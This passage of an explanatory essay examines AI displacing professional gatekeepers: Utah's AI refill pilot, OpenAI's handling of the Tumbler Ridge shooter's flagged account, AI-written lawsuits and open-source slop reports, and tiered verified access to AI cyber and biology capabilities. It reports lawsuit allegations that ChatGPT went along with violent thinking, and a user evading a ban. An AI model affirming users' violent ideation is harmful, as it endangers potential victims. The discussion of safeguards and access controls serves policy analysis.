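The 22 matter most, because in the next phase refills like these could go straight to the pharmacy. They would not necessarily hurt anyone, since the doctors mostly wanted something like a confirming lab result. The 87 are also a problem, because patients wait for a doctor they may not need. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company can tune the system to approve more, but this could also lead to more bad approvals.

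The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. The American College of Physicians says that agreement with doctors does not by itself establish safety. Utah has arranged an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board.

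About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely, but that is little evidence about the few patients whom a suspicious doctor would have turned away.

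### Whose licence is at risk

The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and asked the state to immediately suspend it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. The two have since formed a working group.

The state also assures patients that a licensed physician's name is on each refill and that the licensing standards for these physicians "are untouched". But under its agreement with Doctronic, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI refill, as long as the company keeps to its terms and the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A pharmacist can call the named doctor, but that doctor has much less to lose than an ordinary prescriber.

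Patients can still sue, and each company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims itself. Insurance helps injured patients get compensated, but it gives no individual doctor a reason to double-check. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company would be responsible for the AI's mistakes the way a doctor is.

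The pilot may also make it harder for the patient's own doctor to keep track of the patient. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the physician who wrote the original prescription may not know that Doctronic has renewed it. A doctor who expects a patient to call about a refill and hears nothing might assume the patient has stopped taking the drug. The state's slides list better links to medical records among the changes to the pilot.

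By October 2026, Utah had approved three more healthcare pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Nolla Health, a company in the state's programme, may go beyond renewing prescriptions and use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. Doctors can switch to checking the AI's work afterwards once it has agreed with them at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases.

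Utah is also considering whether AI systems should qualify much as doctors do, with training, a "digital residency" under state supervision and continuing enforcement. That would test competence repeatedly, but the threat of losing the licence could deter only the company, not the software.

### The therapist's duty to protect

Patients tell therapists things they tell nobody else, including that they want to kill someone. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

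Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Many American states now require therapists to act on such threats, and others only allow them to break confidentiality.

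The duty assumes a therapist who has met the patient, usually more than once, and is trained to tell a fantasy from a plan. When people confide in a chatbot, its maker may have a filter and some reviewers, but none of those reviewers has met them. A report may also achieve little, since the psychologist in the Tarasoff case did call the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Jung (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean outlet iNews24.

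In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account without telling the police. At that time OpenAI referred users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as Seek Your Sounds reported, and it judged that hers did not. She evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

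British Columbia and OpenAI dispute who decided not to call the police. The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. Its complaint relies on whistleblowers who told the *Wall Street Journal* that safety staff had recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders had overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that particular executives took part, Jung writes. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, but his apology does not settle whether the company had a legal duty to do so.

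Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and pupils and staff filed 30 more in September. Jung explains that the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI saw the danger and told nobody, and separately that it designed ChatGPT to go along with violent thinking instead of challenging it. Only the first complaint depends on what the police would have done with a report, and nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack.

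According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company. Jung points out that if one did, a company that looks for dangerous conversations could face more liability than one that never looks. The law might therefore discourage companies from looking unless it also required some monitoring.

### New reporting rules

Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI said it had changed its policy and would have sent the attacker's messages to the police under the new one, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) noted that the company gave no earlier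 figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

Two hundred referrals could mean that OpenAI now catches most people who are planning violence, or that it reports many people who are merely angry. Publishing how many referrals led the police to a weapon, a plan or an arrest would help distinguish these possibilities.

By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Such material is far more common and easier to recognise than plans for murder, which explains much of the gap. US law also requires companies to report this material when they find it, but generally lets them choose whether to report a threat to somebody's life.

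OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will respond more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs, and the company is working to apply the same limits to anyone it believes is under 18. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. A therapist would be reluctant to end such a conversation, because patients who are thinking about murder most need to keep talking.

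Canada may make some of this compulsory. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, according to The Canadian Press's *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), though it was unclear whether he meant anything beyond this bill.

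### The cost of reporting users

OpenAI said it set a high threshold because an unexpected visit from the police can be distressing. The number of people affected could be large, which makes this reason stronger than it sounds next to eight deaths. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches 45 of the 50 but also flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 harmless people. If human reviewers clear 99 percent of those and keep all 45 attackers, the police still receive about 11 false reports for every true one.

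These figures are invented, but the basic problem is the same as with screening lawyers for bad character. Novelists, gamers and people with intrusive thoughts write about killing. A police visit would be dangerous for some of them, because officers may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

Eleven police visits to prevent one massacre might still be worthwhile if the visits were brief and polite and the police could do something useful when they reached the person planning it. The psychologist's call about Poddar shows that they may not. Reports also need enough detail to act on, and a chat log may show only a vague threat from a user with a false name.

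Privacy laws, however, can discourage reporting. Jung writes that under South Korean law, a company that gives a user's conversations to the police without being asked may have to show that somebody's life or safety was in urgent danger. A company there could be accused of negligence if it doesn't report a user and of breaching privacy if it does. The Germanwings co-pilot's doctors were in a similar position and did not report him.

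The most serious drawback of reporting may be that people stop confiding. *Doing Their Duty*, a 2014 paper by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about violent patients increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may hide violent thoughts that they know a therapist must report, or therapists may avoid patients who could make them liable. This is one study of a rare outcome, and the states may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

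Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment starts. An AI company could do the same by telling users plainly what it reports and to whom. Some people with violent plans would then hide them, as some do with a therapist, but everyone else could speak more freely.

### State limits on AI therapy

Some American states have restricted AI therapy directly. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but it may not make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada had already prohibited AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. A lighter 2025 law in Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI and limits what the company may do with a user's personal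 information.

These laws apply mainly to products sold as therapy. Many people talk about their troubles to a general chatbot instead, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. The Illinois law could push people from specialised services, whose makers have at least considered emergencies, towards general ones that come with no promise of help. But it should also keep people in Illinois from mistaking a chatbot for a therapist with legal duties towards them.

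### Lawyers and baseless claims

A lawyer who files a lawsuit in an American federal court must vouch for it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is not meant to harass anybody, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. A judge can punish a breach, usually with a fine or an order to pay some of the other side's costs.

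Lawyers therefore have a reason to turn away a client who only wants revenge on a former employer. They also need to earn a living, so they turn away many sound cases too. For a lawyer who works for a third of any winnings, a $6,000 claim with a 90 percent chance of success is worth $1,800 on average. A $600,000 claim with a 10 percent chance is worth $20,000, so the lawyer will probably take it even though it is much weaker.

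Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves, but judges make allowances for their inexperience. Before chatbots, many people with a grievance and no lawyer gave up because they had to find the right court, learn the rules and write something that resembled a legal argument. Those who persisted often filed papers that a judge could tell within minutes were hopeless. A chatbot can now turn a few angry sentences into a fluent complaint, so a judge may have to read closely to discover that a claim is baseless.

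In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability benefits dispute with the insurer turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer told her the case was over. She then tried to reopen it and filed dozens of motions with the chatbot's help, which the insurer says cost it money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

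If the allegations are true, a lawyer refused to pursue a finished claim, as lawyers should, but the refusal didn't stop the client, who got help from AI instead. The cost to the other side can be large. If a company's lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs five hours to answer a motion, answering 40 motions costs $80,000, while the person who files them may spend only time.

### How courts have responded

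Judges have mostly used the powers they already had. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing wrong with using reliable AI, but wrote that existing rules impose "a gatekeeping role on attorneys". Such fines have since become common, and lawyers also risk discipline and public embarrassment.

Fines work less well on people without lawyers. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered Jonathan Karlen, who was representing himself, to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs because 22 of the 24 cases in his brief appeared to be fictitious. Karlen said he had hired an online consultant to prepare the brief and had not known that cases were invented. He was in a business dispute and presumably had some assets, but someone with nothing a court can seize can ignore such an order and file again.

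Some judges require each filing to include a certificate stating whether the writer used AI and that a human has checked the result. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, introduced one of the first such requirements in 2023. A federal appeals court based in New Orleans proposed a similar rule, which would have covered people without lawyers, but dropped it in 2024. Certificates remind careful people to check their citations, but they add little to Rule 11, which already makes signers responsible for what they file. Someone who believes a baseless complaint will also sign the certificate sincerely.

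The strongest measure is to restrict filing. A judge can order someone with a record of abusive lawsuits to get permission before starting another. This restores a gatekeeper for that person and leaves everyone else free to sue. But the order comes only after the harm is done, and a clerk or judge still has to read each request. Federal courts also screen the complaints of people who ask them to waive the $405 filing fee, and must dismiss the frivolous ones. AI could presumably help read these filings, but a court that let software dismiss lawsuits would create another unaccountable gatekeeper.

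Lawsuits by people without lawyers might rise because people with good claims can finally bring them, so a rise alone would not show that AI is causing abuse. A better measure is whether judges dismiss a larger share of these lawsuits as frivolous than they did before chatbots. If that share stays level while the total doubles, the courts receive twice as many frivolous lawsuits and twice as many others.

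### The people these gatekeepers turned away

Most of the people who never reached a doctor, therapist or lawyer lacked money, time or a professional nearby, and were not dangerous. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. These problems include evictions, debts and domestic violence, and losing such a case can leave a family homeless or unsafe.

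Medicine has similar gaps. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a finding that 24 of the state's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state's number of primary care doctors per head fell by 14 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to preliminary figures from the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review. In a survey reported by Medical Economics (2026), new patients in large American cities waited about 26 days for an appointment. Someone whose heart medicine runs out on Friday cannot wait that long, and missing a refill can do more harm than getting one after an imperfect check.

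The research on licensing strengthens this objection, because it found little evidence that stricter licensing generally improves quality. If the gatekeepers mostly exclude the poor and rarely stop anyone dangerous, replacing them helps many people and reduces safety only slightly.

Some evidence suggests that AI does help. In a trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with mental health problems either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list (Heinz et al., *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. But experts had built Therabot for this purpose and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, so an unsupervised general chatbot might not do as well. The trial does suggest that a few professionals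 can supervise care for many more patients than they could treat themselves.

In law, the evidence is mostly about individual cases. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, lost her eviction case at trial, then used ChatGPT and another AI service to prepare an appeal and won. People who win are more likely to talk to reporters, and nobody knows how many others followed a chatbot's advice and lost a case that a lawyer would have told them to settle.

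In anecdotal reports from Utah's pilot, patients liked being able to use the service in their own language at any hour and some pharmacists found it convenient, but the state says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The service may miss some of the people who need it most. Patients need internet access and an old label to photograph, and those who learn at the pharmacy counter that their prescription has expired still go home without their medication, according to Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026).

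The case for removing the gatekeeper is strongest when a mistake would mainly hurt the person who chose to use the AI and someone could still correct it. Refilling a common blood-pressure drug fits that description fairly well. A lawsuit doesn't, because the defendant never agreed to take part. A large insurer can afford to answer 40 motions, but someone whose neighbour sues with a chatbot's help may not be able to pay a lawyer to answer even one, and may have to use a chatbot too.

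## Open-source software: when writing a patch took effort

Answering a chatbot-written lawsuit takes far more work than producing it, and volunteers who maintain open-source software face the same imbalance when strangers send them changes and bug reports.

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Much of it is on the hosting site GitHub, where anyone with an account can propose a change, called a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers*, who control the official version, read and test the change, then merge it into the code or reject it. Anyone can also report a bug. People who find a security flaw usually report it privately, so that the maintainers can fix it before criminals learn of it.

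Most open-source projects have only one maintainer, often unpaid, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report on a talk by the programmer Daniel Stenberg. These maintainers could still consider everything strangers sent because there was little of it. Someone who wanted to fix a fault had to find the relevant code, understand it, write the change and test it, and few people did all that for a program they didn't care about.

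Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, wrote in February 2026 that AI had "eliminated the natural barrier to entry" that let projects trust people by default. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning worthless AI output. They found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42 percent of the total. The search missed slop that maintainers closed without marking it, so the true number is probably higher. But the only reason some maintainers gave for the label was that the change looked AI-written to them.

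### Effort as a costly signal

The effort of writing a patch helps a maintainer judge contributors only if serious people need less of it than careless ones. Suppose anyone would work up to five hours on a plausible patch to a well-known project, because having sent one looks good on a CV. A programmer who uses the software every day can write one in two hours, while somebody who only wants the CV entry would need 20, so only the programmer sends one. Once AI can write a plausible patch in ten minutes, both send one, and the maintainer can no longer tell them apart by who sends a patch.

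Making everybody do more work does not solve this, because a six-hour form would put off people with good reports as well as people with bad ones. A charge can work better if people whose reports are right get it back. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each security report and paying $20 for each real flaw. Someone whose reports are right nine times in ten would gain $8 per report on average, while someone who is right one time in 20 would lose $9.

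Stenberg had already rejected an entry fee for security reports to curl, the data-transfer program he founded. He wrote on his blog that he expected international payments and refund disputes to create more work, and some honest researchers to stay away. Among people who send bad reports, a fee also deters only those who know that their reports are bad. Stenberg said in his talk that many people believe a chatbot will find a security problem if they ask it to.

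### How Vouch works

Hashimoto responded that month by releasing Vouch, a free tool. A project that uses it keeps a text file listing the people it trusts and the people it has blocked. When somebody opens a pull request, Vouch checks the file and can automatically close the request if that person isn't listed as trusted.

To get onto the list in Hashimoto's own projects, newcomers only have to introduce themselves in a public discussion thread and say how they would like to contribute. Someone with permission to change the project's code then vouches for them, usually in a comment. Vouched users cannot vouch for others or merge their own changes, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. A later version lets projects name additional people who may vouch.

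Maintainers can also denounce users who behave badly, which blocks them from contributing. Each project decides whom to accept and why. Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will eventually share their lists automatically, so that a vouch or denouncement in one carries over to the others.

Vouch mainly gives contributors something to lose. In an open project, someone whose account is banned can open another and carry on. With Vouch, the new account isn't on the list, so its owner has to persuade a maintainer again. Vouch does little to restore the filter that effort used to provide, because an AI system can write a friendly introduction.

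### Newcomers, patient attackers and bought reputations

Vouch may put off contributors a project wants. Someone who spots a mistake in the manual might correct it, but not if they first have to introduce themselves and wait for approval. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that such barriers help projects survive but make it harder for new people to join. Leaving the project open is also risky. *You can contribute if you* (2026) points out that AI may let contributors skip the learning that turns some of them into maintainers. If projects shared their lists, a maintainer who unfairly denounced a newcomer after a quarrel could shut them out of many projects at once.

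A patient attacker can earn trust by doing useful work. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project helpful patches, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 published two versions with a hidden back door that could have let an attacker take over many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils before most Linux users had received the new versions.

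Vouch would not have stopped Jia Tan, whose early patches would have earned a vouch from any reasonable maintainer. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that restricting outsiders reduces the number of bad submissions but leaves the problem of trust, because most attackers get in through people or accounts that a project already trusts. Chiang thinks projects need more people to review changes and tighter control over who can publish them. The XZ attack took more than two years of competent work for a single target, but an attacker with today's AI agents could probably build up a dozen identities like Jia Tan at once.

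People can also buy or fake reputations. A *Show HN* post by rosslazer introduced an index that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives each user a score. A vouch from a project with many stars, which work like bookmarks, counts for more. But people sell GitHub stars in bulk, so an attacker could set up a project, buy stars for it and use it to vouch for accomplices.

Sharing lists also makes every project depend on the least careful one, because an impostor has to fool only one project to get onto the shared list. Companies that sell DNA have a similar problem.

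### Adoption, and GitHub's own limits

Within 11 days, 3,024 GitHub users had starred Vouch and 45 had copied it, according to ecosyste.ms, but those figures measure interest, not use. Hashimoto adopted it for Ghostty, his terminal program. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many other projects use it or whether it reduces bad submissions without losing good ones.

GitHub has since built simpler limits into its site. In June 2026, it began letting maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Maintainers can also accept bug reports only from named collaborators, which shuts out users who notice a fault but do not write code. In October, GitHub began letting maintainers exempt people from the cap if their accounts are old enough or the project has merged enough of their changes. The age rule is easier to cheat, because an attacker can buy an old account.

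Outright bans on AI are less common. Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of prominent projects. In November 2026 it listed 221 projects, 24 of which banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the rest accepted AI help on conditions such as disclosure or human review. Raskin and colleagues found that only 14 percent of people who submitted slop had disclosed using AI, so a disclosure rule depends on the people least likely to be honest.

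### Judging the change instead of the person

A contributor's reputation is also a less reliable guide to any particular change than it used to be, because a trusted programmer may now send code that an agent wrote, and a stranger may have checked every line of their own submission. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) therefore recommends asking for evidence about the change itself, including how the contributor tested it and what its known limits are.

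Reviewers seem to be moving in this direction. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 82 percent said that a professional response to feedback strongly affects whether they take a newcomer's AI-written change seriously, and almost as many said the same about proper evidence of testing. The survey measured opinions about credibility and did not test whether changes with these features were better.

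AI can also imitate some of this evidence. When Stenberg questioned people who had sent AI-written reports, they pasted his questions into a chatbot and replied with profuse apologies and more nonsense. Tests that the project runs itself are harder to fake. At curl, about 200 automated checks run on every pull request before a person has to look at it. Stenberg thought these checks were why pull requests had caused curl little trouble as of January 2026, when its security reports were already out of control.

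### The slop in curl's security reports

Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles all contain curl, and Stenberg estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. From April 2019 the project paid for reports of security flaws, up to $10,000 for a critical one. It received reports of 87 real flaws and paid out more than $100,000.

Until 2024, roughly one report in six described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than one in 20 did. In May 2025, for example, a reporter claimed to have found a serious flaw in how curl handles a new web protocol. The report included technical logs and looked convincing, but the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the logs were made up. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it.

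Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team spent between half an hour and three hours on each report, according to Stenberg's blog. If each report took three hours of work in total, the team needed 18 hours to find one real flaw when one report in six was real, and 75 hours when one in 25 was.

Stenberg first made reporters declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to make things up.

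### Better reports and more work

Reports dropped substantially for about a month. They came back in March, and by April curl was getting twice as many as in 2025, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts. Nearly all the reporters had used AI, but the slop had almost gone. Between 15 and 16 percent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs.

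Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who were guessing for money. Better AI models probably explain more of the improvement, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Reports also kept coming after the rewards ended, so money had not been the only reason people sent them.

The better reports gave the security team more work. In 2025 curl was getting three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). At a confirmation rate of 5 percent, that is about one real flaw every six weeks, while seven reports a week at 15 percent is about one a week. For each flaw, the team has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. Even a false report takes longer to dismiss if it is well argued. In *The pressure*, written in May,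 Stenberg said that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

The team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. Paying customers did not complain, and no emergency arose, though Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. He argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the team can't ignore the reports for good, because many of the flaws are real and users would remain exposed to them. Attackers can also use the same AI tools to look for flaws in curl.

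### Late 2026

The load was still heavy that autumn. In October, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, including its first high-severity one since 2023. Soon afterwards, about ten new reports arrived each day. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw and doesn't reduce the work each report needs, but it does let the team share that work. The project's disclosure policy also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice" instead of pasting in pages of AI text. Pull requests had also become a burden by then, and curl cut the limit to two open pull requests per contributor.

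AI companies are now sending reports too. In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it described, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

The sender can do more of this sorting. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of AI findings down to 99 checked reports before passing them to six projects. With this approach, the organisation that chose to run the scan does the checking, and it usually has far more staff and money than the maintainers.

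AI has also brought curl more helpers. By late November the project had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and 5 of its 14 most active authors were newcomers, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November. He thinks many of them got help and confidence from AI, and that public reporting gave them problems to work on. Maintainers still review every change, so for now the newcomers take up more of Stenberg's time. In his newsletter of 5 December, he wrote that the team had received another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner that week and would not look at them until after its next release.

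## Identity checks and tiered access to AI models

Vouch lets a software project screen the people who send it code. AI companies have started to screen people earlier, when they ask a model for help with dangerous work. Under *verified access*, a company gives certain capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Because people now get much of their skill from AI models, checking users before they get that help is the most direct way to restore the screening that people's need for training used to provide.

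### Why the wording of a request is not enough

A penetration tester who wants to persuade a server's owner to fix a flaw may ask a model to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and a criminal who wants to break in may make the same request. This is an example of the *dual-use problem*, in which the same answer can help or harm depending on who receives it. A company that judges requests only by their content must either help both people or refuse both.

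Common safeguards do not solve this problem, as Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model takes it away from everyone. Refusal training and filters can consider a user's purpose, but they must infer it from what the user writes, which may be false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 requests fall into this grey area and 20 of them come from attackers. Refusing them all turns away 9,980 honest requests, and answering them all helps with 20 attacks. If an identity check lets through 80 percent of the honest requests and 10 percent of the attackers', the company answers 7,984 honest requests and two from attackers. The check blocks 18 of the attackers' requests, but nearly 2,000 honest requests still go unanswered.

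### Wybitul's proposal

The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology. A classifier sorts what the model is writing into these categories. If an answer falls into one of them, the system checks whether the user has the required credentials. Everyday answers need no credentials, and the system blocks clearly harmful ones for everyone. Wybitul wants the requirements to be public, so that people can get their credentials before they need them.

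The first version of the system would have a single high-risk category, covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks. To unlock it, users would need a work email address and confirmation from their institution that they belong there. Outside firms that already verify identities would do the checking. If an answer was clearly high-risk, an unverified user would get a refusal listing the missing credentials. In borderline cases the model would continue answering, but the system would keep a fuller log for later review. Verified users would get answers without interruption, and the system would log those too.

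The classifier is the hard part because a small, fast one may not be able to interpret a much stronger model's output. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model. Only one small module would be trained on the examples of advanced virology, and the model would have to switch that module on to use the knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. This is still a theory that needs testing in large models. Wybitul calls the whole framework a first step and accepts that it would raise privacy concerns, give people unequal access and sometimes block harmless work.

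### OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers

OpenAI began automated identity checks for cybersecurity users in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it launched two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as The Stack reported.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that helps protect the account from thieves. For organisations, the identity-verification company Persona checks the business and OpenAI then makes its own assessment, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

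Blue makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to models made for security work. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, relax their refusals only for Red users. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires additional approval.

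Approved organisations must still switch on access for particular users or projects. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. Approval does not exempt them from OpenAI's normal storage of requests, though some customers can arrange to avoid it.

An individual can lose access by cancelling the paid plan or removing the security key. Under its contract with OpenAI, an organisation must report suspected misuse immediately and cover third-party claims that result from a breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend the organisation "in its sole discretion", without a refund. OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

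### Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos Preview model to the general public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It started instead by giving access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

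That month Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that filters send some of the cybersecurity and biology requests made to Fable 5 to a different model.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

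| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity, business details, description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of security work, staff background checks | 75 |
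| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government | 25 |

Individuals need a passport or other physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if, among other things, at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security. This requirement deliberately brings back a skill barrier, since someone who relies on AI for all their hacking would struggle to earn such a certificate. However, the exams do not test honesty.

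Anthropic keeps data on participants' use to check for misuse, except where an organisation has an exemption. Extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

There is some evidence that the restrictions work. Between December 2025 and August 2026, only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and in that case somebody was illicitly using a model's output to train another. But Mythos had few users, and Fable had been on sale for less than three months. Anthropic's report also covers only selected cases and leaves out any misuse that the company didn't notice.

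### Access for biologists

OpenAI relaxes its biology safeguards only for organisations. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the applicant must prove their identity and their authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit its mission. OpenAI also asks organisations to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who watches for them. Organisations must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund.

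OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. The Research tier gives a limited group of organisations the newest model for more advanced work and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly even though its model is older, possibly to compensate for less thorough vetting.

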